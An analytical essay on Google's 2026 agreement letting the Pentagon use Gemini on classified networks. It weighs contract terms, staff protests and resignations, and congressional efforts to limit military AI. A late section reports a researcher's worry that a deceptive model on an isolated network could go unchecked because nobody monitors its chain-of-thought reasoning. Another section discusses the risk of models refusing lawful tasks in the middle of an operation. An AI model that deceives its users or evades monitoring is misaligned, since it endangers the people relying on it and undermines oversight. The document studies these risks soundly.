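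The difference on weapons is smaller than it looks. OpenAI's clause applies only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control, so it adds little. OpenAI says the contract locks in those rules as they stood at signing, which would help if the Pentagon later relaxed them. It also argues that a model confined to the cloud cannot power a fully autonomous weapon. That limit may keep the model from running on board a drone, but the model could still help choose targets from a distance.

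The safety filters probably matter most in practice, because they work without anyone having to notice a breach and go to court. OpenAI also presents its security-cleared engineers as a safeguard. Under the amendment that The Intercept obtained, those engineers also help government employees use the system in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told Nolan that Google's agreement appeared "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's. Bullock also found it more permissive, but cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that other clauses might undermine its assurances. Google's terms are weaker overall, judging by the available text.

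OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms OpenAI got. Google signed two months later on terms that appear looser, so either the Pentagon did not offer Google the same protections or Google did not insist on them.

### The May 1 announcement and classified use since

Four days after Google signed, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks. The first version of the announcement listed Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. A few hours later the Pentagon added Oracle, Breaking Defense reported. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, and their stated aims include helping to "augment warfighter decision-making in complex operational environments", according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

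Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) notes that the Pentagon described the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use". This is the best official evidence that Google's deal is as broad as reported, though it does not confirm the individual clauses. The eight companies are not interchangeable as model suppliers, since Nvidia mainly makes chips and Oracle mainly sells databases and cloud services.

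The Pentagon has permission to use Gemini on classified networks, but that does not show how much it uses it there. When Michael described in September what had replaced Claude on the Maven Smart System, he praised ChatGPT and Grok and mentioned Gemini only as an example of a model that might have fallen behind the leaders. Gemini may well be in use on other classified systems. Google's spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the company's classified and unclassified government work included logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation and fleet maintenance, but did not specify which of these involve secret data or Gemini.

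Classified work can go much further than that list, as the military's use of Claude shows. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification".

### The case for the agreement

The Pentagon's main argument is about authority. Voters elect the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws, and courts enforce them, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would determine the future of the armed forces. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement for the America First Policy Institute, makes the point more moderately. It accepts that a company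 may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects when a supplier of mission-critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

Amodei agrees with part of this. He wrote in February that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he offered to help it move to another supplier. The remaining dispute is whether a company that sells to the military may rule out some lawful uses in advance.

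The Pentagon also has a practical worry, which the appeals court took seriously, about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing an operation to fail. Lin found that Anthropic had no way to access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, so the more plausible risk comes from updates. Hegseth's memo calls for the newest models within 30 days of their public release. Each new version behaves as its maker has trained it to, and might refuse a lawful task in the middle of a mission. The military could avoid this risk only by keeping old models "trapped in amber", as the appeals court put it. The Pentagon tests models before using them, which should catch many such refusals but probably not all. Google's promise to adjust its filters addresses the refusals that testing misses.

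Another argument for bringing in Google is that the Pentagon should not depend on one company. Michael told reporters that, whatever happened with Anthropic, it had been a mistake that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model", because the leading model can change every month. The past year supports him, since more than six months after Trump's order, the Pentagon was still moving the last of its classified work off Claude. But having many suppliers also makes the "any lawful use" rule less necessary, because the Pentagon can give a task that one company forbids to another that allows it.

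Supporters also argue that democracies need the best AI because their rivals will have it. When Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, it cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to The Next Web. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote in a blog post that AI had become important for protecting "national security". OpenAI makes the same case, pointing to adversaries that are building AI into their own systems.

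Anthropic accepts most of this argument, which is why it supplied the military. The disagreement is over whether its two exclusions would put the United States at a disadvantage, and Hegseth's memo gives no example of a mission that a usage policy had blocked. A supporter could reply that nobody knows in advance which uses a war will require. Against a swarm of drones, for instance, waiting for a human decision might take too long.

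In its own defense of the deal, Google puts more weight on staying involved. In a memo answering staff who opposed the deal, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote that "staying engaged with governments" would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*, which cites the Financial Times. A Google spokesperson called the company "proud to be part of a broad consortium" supporting national security.

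Some evidence suggests that suppliers can influence the Pentagon by working with it. OpenAI obtained stronger contract language on surveillance days after its deal, and says the Pentagon planned a working group with AI and cloud companies on new capabilities and privacy. Under its 2025 contract, Google was already briefing officials and teaching seminars on responsible AI. But OpenAI won its changes under heavy public pressure, and the reported terms of Google's agreement let it advise the Pentagon but not stop it.

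Supporters can add that Google gives up little by accepting nonbinding language. Its public position on surveillance and weapons is much the same as the reported contract wording, and the Pentagon says it does not intend to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. If the Pentagon means this, binding limits would restrict it little today, and it would be objecting mainly on the principle that a supplier should not set them.

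## The case against and where the two sides part

Critics of the classified agreement all think Google should not have accepted the reported terms. They disagree about what it should have done instead, so a reply to one critic may not answer another.

### Who objects, and what each asks for

Just before the signing, more than 600 Google employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse classified AI work altogether. About a week later it had around 1,000 signatures, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan. Compliance with their demand is easy to check without seeing inside a secret network, because people only need to know whether Google has classified contracts. But the demand is very broad, and would rule out translating documents and defending networks along with choosing targets.

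Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, signed the letter although he thought it drew the line in the wrong place. He wanted a contract with enforceable limits. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes how he sent a 25-page proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Junior staff reviewed it, but the senior staff never got back to him, and a few weeks later Google signed.

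Turner later published the proposal in a form that any AI company could adopt, as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. It has two limits:

- **Force.** The company's AI may not be part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless an identifiable person makes an independent judgment about each attack. A system that recommends targets too fast for anyone to evaluate them fails this test, even if a person nominally approves each one. Defenses against incoming missiles are exempt.
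- **Profiling.** Agencies may not use the AI to turn bulk data into profiles or risk scores of people they were not already investigating for specific reasons. This includes data bought from brokers. Analyzing an individual American would require a judge's approval.

A seven-member review body, including four people from the company's AI research division, would check contracts against these limits but could not block any. A yearly report to the AI staff would state how many times the chief executive had overridden the body's findings. If the Pentagon demanded "all lawful use", the company would ask to see the legal memos that justified each use.

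Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected these terms, and says Google could then have walked away. So in April 2026, his proposal and the staff letter would probably both have led to no deal. Unlike the letter, his proposal would let Google sign if the Pentagon were willing to accept limits.

In a July 6 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Hegseth to disclose by July 20 the full terms of all eight classified agreements, any changes proposed during negotiations, and whether the Pentagon had offered other companies terms it did not offer Anthropic. Warren also opposes the "all lawful use" standard, but her letter does not ask Google to withdraw. Supporters of the deal should find her request for disclosure the hardest to oppose, because Congress needs to know what the contracts allow if elected officials rather than companies are to set the limits.

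### The departures

Turner left on June 9, 2026. René Mayrhofer, a Google director who worked on Android security, resigned the same month and said management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*).

Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who worked on electricity grids, resigned in October. She had stopped working the day after the April deal became public, using sick leave and vacation, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Better contract wording would probably not have kept her, because she also objected to Google's cloud contract with Israel and, in her resignation letter, called the race to deploy AI agents "a terrible idea" in today's society.

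The BBC reported that month that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The known departures are few for a company of Google's size. Some people may have left quietly because Google employees sign a lifetime agreement not to disparage the company. Breese's *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (2026) reports that in early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the agreement against former employees who criticize Google.

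Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini, had also left by early August. In 2018 he had pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and in March 2026 he signed a court brief backing Anthropic. Turner had hoped that Dean would threaten to resign over the Pentagon deal, but no public evidence ties Dean's departure to it.

### Whether the law is limit enough

Supporters say that elected lawmakers, not companies, should decide what the military may do. They could add that a company's own limits are easy to remove. Google dropped its weapons pledge with a blog post, whereas Congress must vote to repeal a law. Critics answer that there is not yet much law to rely on for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

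Bulk data is their better example. The Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 and the USA Freedom Act of 2015 seem to prohibit mass surveillance of Americans. But the legal experts Nolan consulted pointed out that agencies can get around these laws by buying data from brokers. Until recently, the labor involved also limited surveillance. Analysts could combine location records, purchases and social media posts for only a few people, but a model can do it for a great many.

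Warren writes that the Pentagon regularly acquires vast commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. She asks whether it analyzes them with AI, but does not claim that it has used Gemini to do so. She also blurs two practices by calling such purchases "incidental collection", a term that normally means picking up Americans' communications while spying on foreigners. But the critics are right that "any lawful use" does not rule out AI analysis of purchased data. The Pentagon's statement that it does not intend mass surveillance helps only if the Pentagon counts such analysis as surveillance. Supporters can fairly reply that a law on purchased data would be a better remedy than a clause in Google's contract, because it would bind every agency and supplier.

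No US law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's policy on them is vague. Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That could mean that a person approves every strike, or that a commander releases a weapon over an area and lets it find its own targets. The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The phrase "appropriate human oversight and control" in Google's reported terms has the same weakness. The Pentagon can also rewrite its directive, and Warren asked whether it plans to.

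The directive does require a review process for autonomous weapons. Gemini is also unlikely to be used to fly a drone. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said current language models are too slow and too large for that, and was more worried about the precedent for later systems.

A more immediate danger is that a model will suggest targets faster than people can check them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" to keep operators from approving targets automatically, Axios reported. Five seconds is very little time to judge whether a building has civilians in it. Turner's test of whether the pace leaves time for real evaluation is better but harder to enforce.

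On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defense bill that would write the directive's "human judgment" requirement into law and define it in more detail. People would have to be able to supervise and stop an autonomous weapon, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The draft would also set up a database of failures and near misses and ban the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch.

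O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly contributed language on keeping human authority over lethal force. The committee does not oppose autonomous weapons, however, and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft is also less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals, according to the Arms Control Association, so it offers the least protection where the law is weakest. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) also find important gaps in the Senate's efforts in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*.

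None of this was law by late October. On October 15, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version of the bill passed by the full House with the Senate committee's draft. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong limits. The final text will settle much of the argument about weapons. A clear Pentagon answer to Warren's question about purchased data would be the most useful document on surveillance.

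### What Google can see

When a company uses Gemini through an ordinary API, its requests go to Google's computers, where Google can scan them for misuse. Turner says managers reassured staff that the Pentagon gets only API access, and he thinks this was misleading. He guesses that Google installs servers inside a secured military data center. The Pentagon's software would send requests to those servers, and nothing would travel back to Google.

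Turner did not see the setup, but he is probably right that it is isolated. Classified systems must be separate from the commercial cloud, and Google Distributed Cloud can run that way. Google has said the access includes its own infrastructure, but Google can own a server without being able to see what people do on it.

Google's defenders can say that this is how a classified system should work. Letting a supplier read secret requests would create a security risk, and the military has lawyers, commanders and inspectors general to deal with misuse. Turner agrees that Google engineers should not see what the military is doing. But his proposal would restrict any use for targeting or profiling to systems that the company could monitor and suspend, which is hard to reconcile with that view. The Pentagon was never likely to accept such an arrangement, given its complaints about Anthropic. The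 proposal also calls for a neutral auditor chosen by both sides, which is more realistic.

Without such a check, a supplier may never learn what its model did. Turner gives the example of a girls' school in Iran that was bombed during the war. He says Anthropic's chief executive still does not know what part, if any, Claude played.

Turner also worries that the model itself could deceive its users. Models like Gemini can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It is not a fully accurate record of how the model reached its answer, but it can reveal deception. Turner expects Google's case for the safety of its most advanced models to depend heavily on people checking this reasoning. He fears that nobody with the right training would check it on an isolated military network, where a deceptive model would have access to powerful people and systems.

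This concern should matter to the Pentagon as much as to its critics, since a deceptive model would endanger military operations. Turner assumes the military has no trained monitors, and he may be wrong. Google's 2025 contract includes briefings on model performance and risks, which could cover this kind of monitoring. But Hegseth ranked slow adoption as a greater risk than imperfect alignment in his January memo, which suggests that monitoring may not be the top priority.

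The Pentagon could answer most of these questions by publishing a short technical description of where the servers are, who keeps the logs, and who reads the model's reasoning. It could do this without revealing any mission.

### Whether taking part gives influence

Hassabis told his biographer that he had first wanted safety arrangements for DeepMind that did not depend on trust. He later decided to build trust instead and to have a seat "at the table" when safety questions came up. The argument is reasonable, since someone who resigns loses access to the decision-makers. Turner replies that Hassabis had that seat throughout the Pentagon talks and the result still contained no binding concession to worried staff, though he grants that Hassabis may have prevented something worse.

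The best evidence for Google's side is that it reportedly stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently because of an internal ethics review. Turner credits the company for this. The decision shows that Google will still turn down some military work, even without its old list of banned uses.

But a drone contract has an obvious purpose, and Google could examine it before signing. The classified agreement covers uses that nobody has to describe to Google in advance. Google reportedly asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms, and its reviewers cannot judge that for a use they never hear about. The withdrawal is therefore good evidence that Google still controls what it bids for, but weak evidence that it can influence what the Pentagon does with Gemini.

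OpenAI's revised surveillance terms suggest that a company working with the government has more influence when it also faces outside pressure. Its first classified deal led to customer boycotts and at least one senior resignation, according to Nolan. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic". The boycotts gave OpenAI a reason to renegotiate, which it could do because it already had a relationship with the government. Google's deal attracted less attention, even among its own employees.

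The negotiating drafts would show how hard Google pushed for binding limits. If the Pentagon struck out limits that Google had requested, Hassabis and his colleagues had some influence inside the company but not enough at the Pentagon. Turner's criticism is fair if Google never asked for any. Warren's request for proposed changes to the contracts would cover these drafts.

### Whether refusing changes anything

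The 2026 letter drew about a third as many signatures as the 2018 protest over Project Maven, and this time Google went ahead with the deal. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened staff and that Google had made organizing harder by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Many employees also didn't know about the deal. Turner says that Google never announced it internally and that he learned of it from a group chat.

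OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so the Pentagon would still have had suppliers if Google had refused.

Supporters say refusal is pointless mainly because the military work continues without the company that refuses. Maven continued without Google, and the Pentagon has been replacing Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's refusal did not immediately end military use of Claude, which reportedly continued in operations in Iran as the Pentagon blacklisted the company, according to Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*.

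The refusal did make the wording of military AI contracts a public issue, which helps explain the backlash against OpenAI's deal. Advocates told Axios in April that congressional interest was picking up, and the Senate committee approved its draft less than two months later. The war in Iran was also drawing attention to military AI, so Anthropic deserves only part of the credit.

In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven in 2018 and might back out again. The brief that Dean and other Google researchers had signed in support of Anthropic added to their concern. The protests thus made Google a less attractive supplier for a while. They may also have given it a reason to accept looser terms than OpenAI did, to prove that it was reliable, although that is a guess.

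Turner's stronger claim is that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could have achieved more by refusing together. He accepts that xAI would have supplied the Pentagon anyway. Replacing Anthropic alone was slow, so losing three leading developers would have been a serious problem. But competitors who agree on terms for a customer may face antitrust problems, and each company would have been tempted to take the contracts the others gave up.

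Tillipman sees a deeper problem in regulating military AI through contracts, an approach she calls "flexible yet profoundly inadequate". Her criticism applies to both Turner's proposed terms and Google's actual ones, since either set would bind only the companies that signed it. Turner partly agrees. He wants legislation eventually, and his proposal allows the company to drop its limits if Congress passes substantial rules.

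If the full appeals court rehears Anthropic's case and strikes down the remaining designation, a supplier that rejects the Pentagon's terms would still risk losing a contract but would have less reason to fear a blacklist. The best test of how much that threat mattered would be whether another large AI company then refused the terms.
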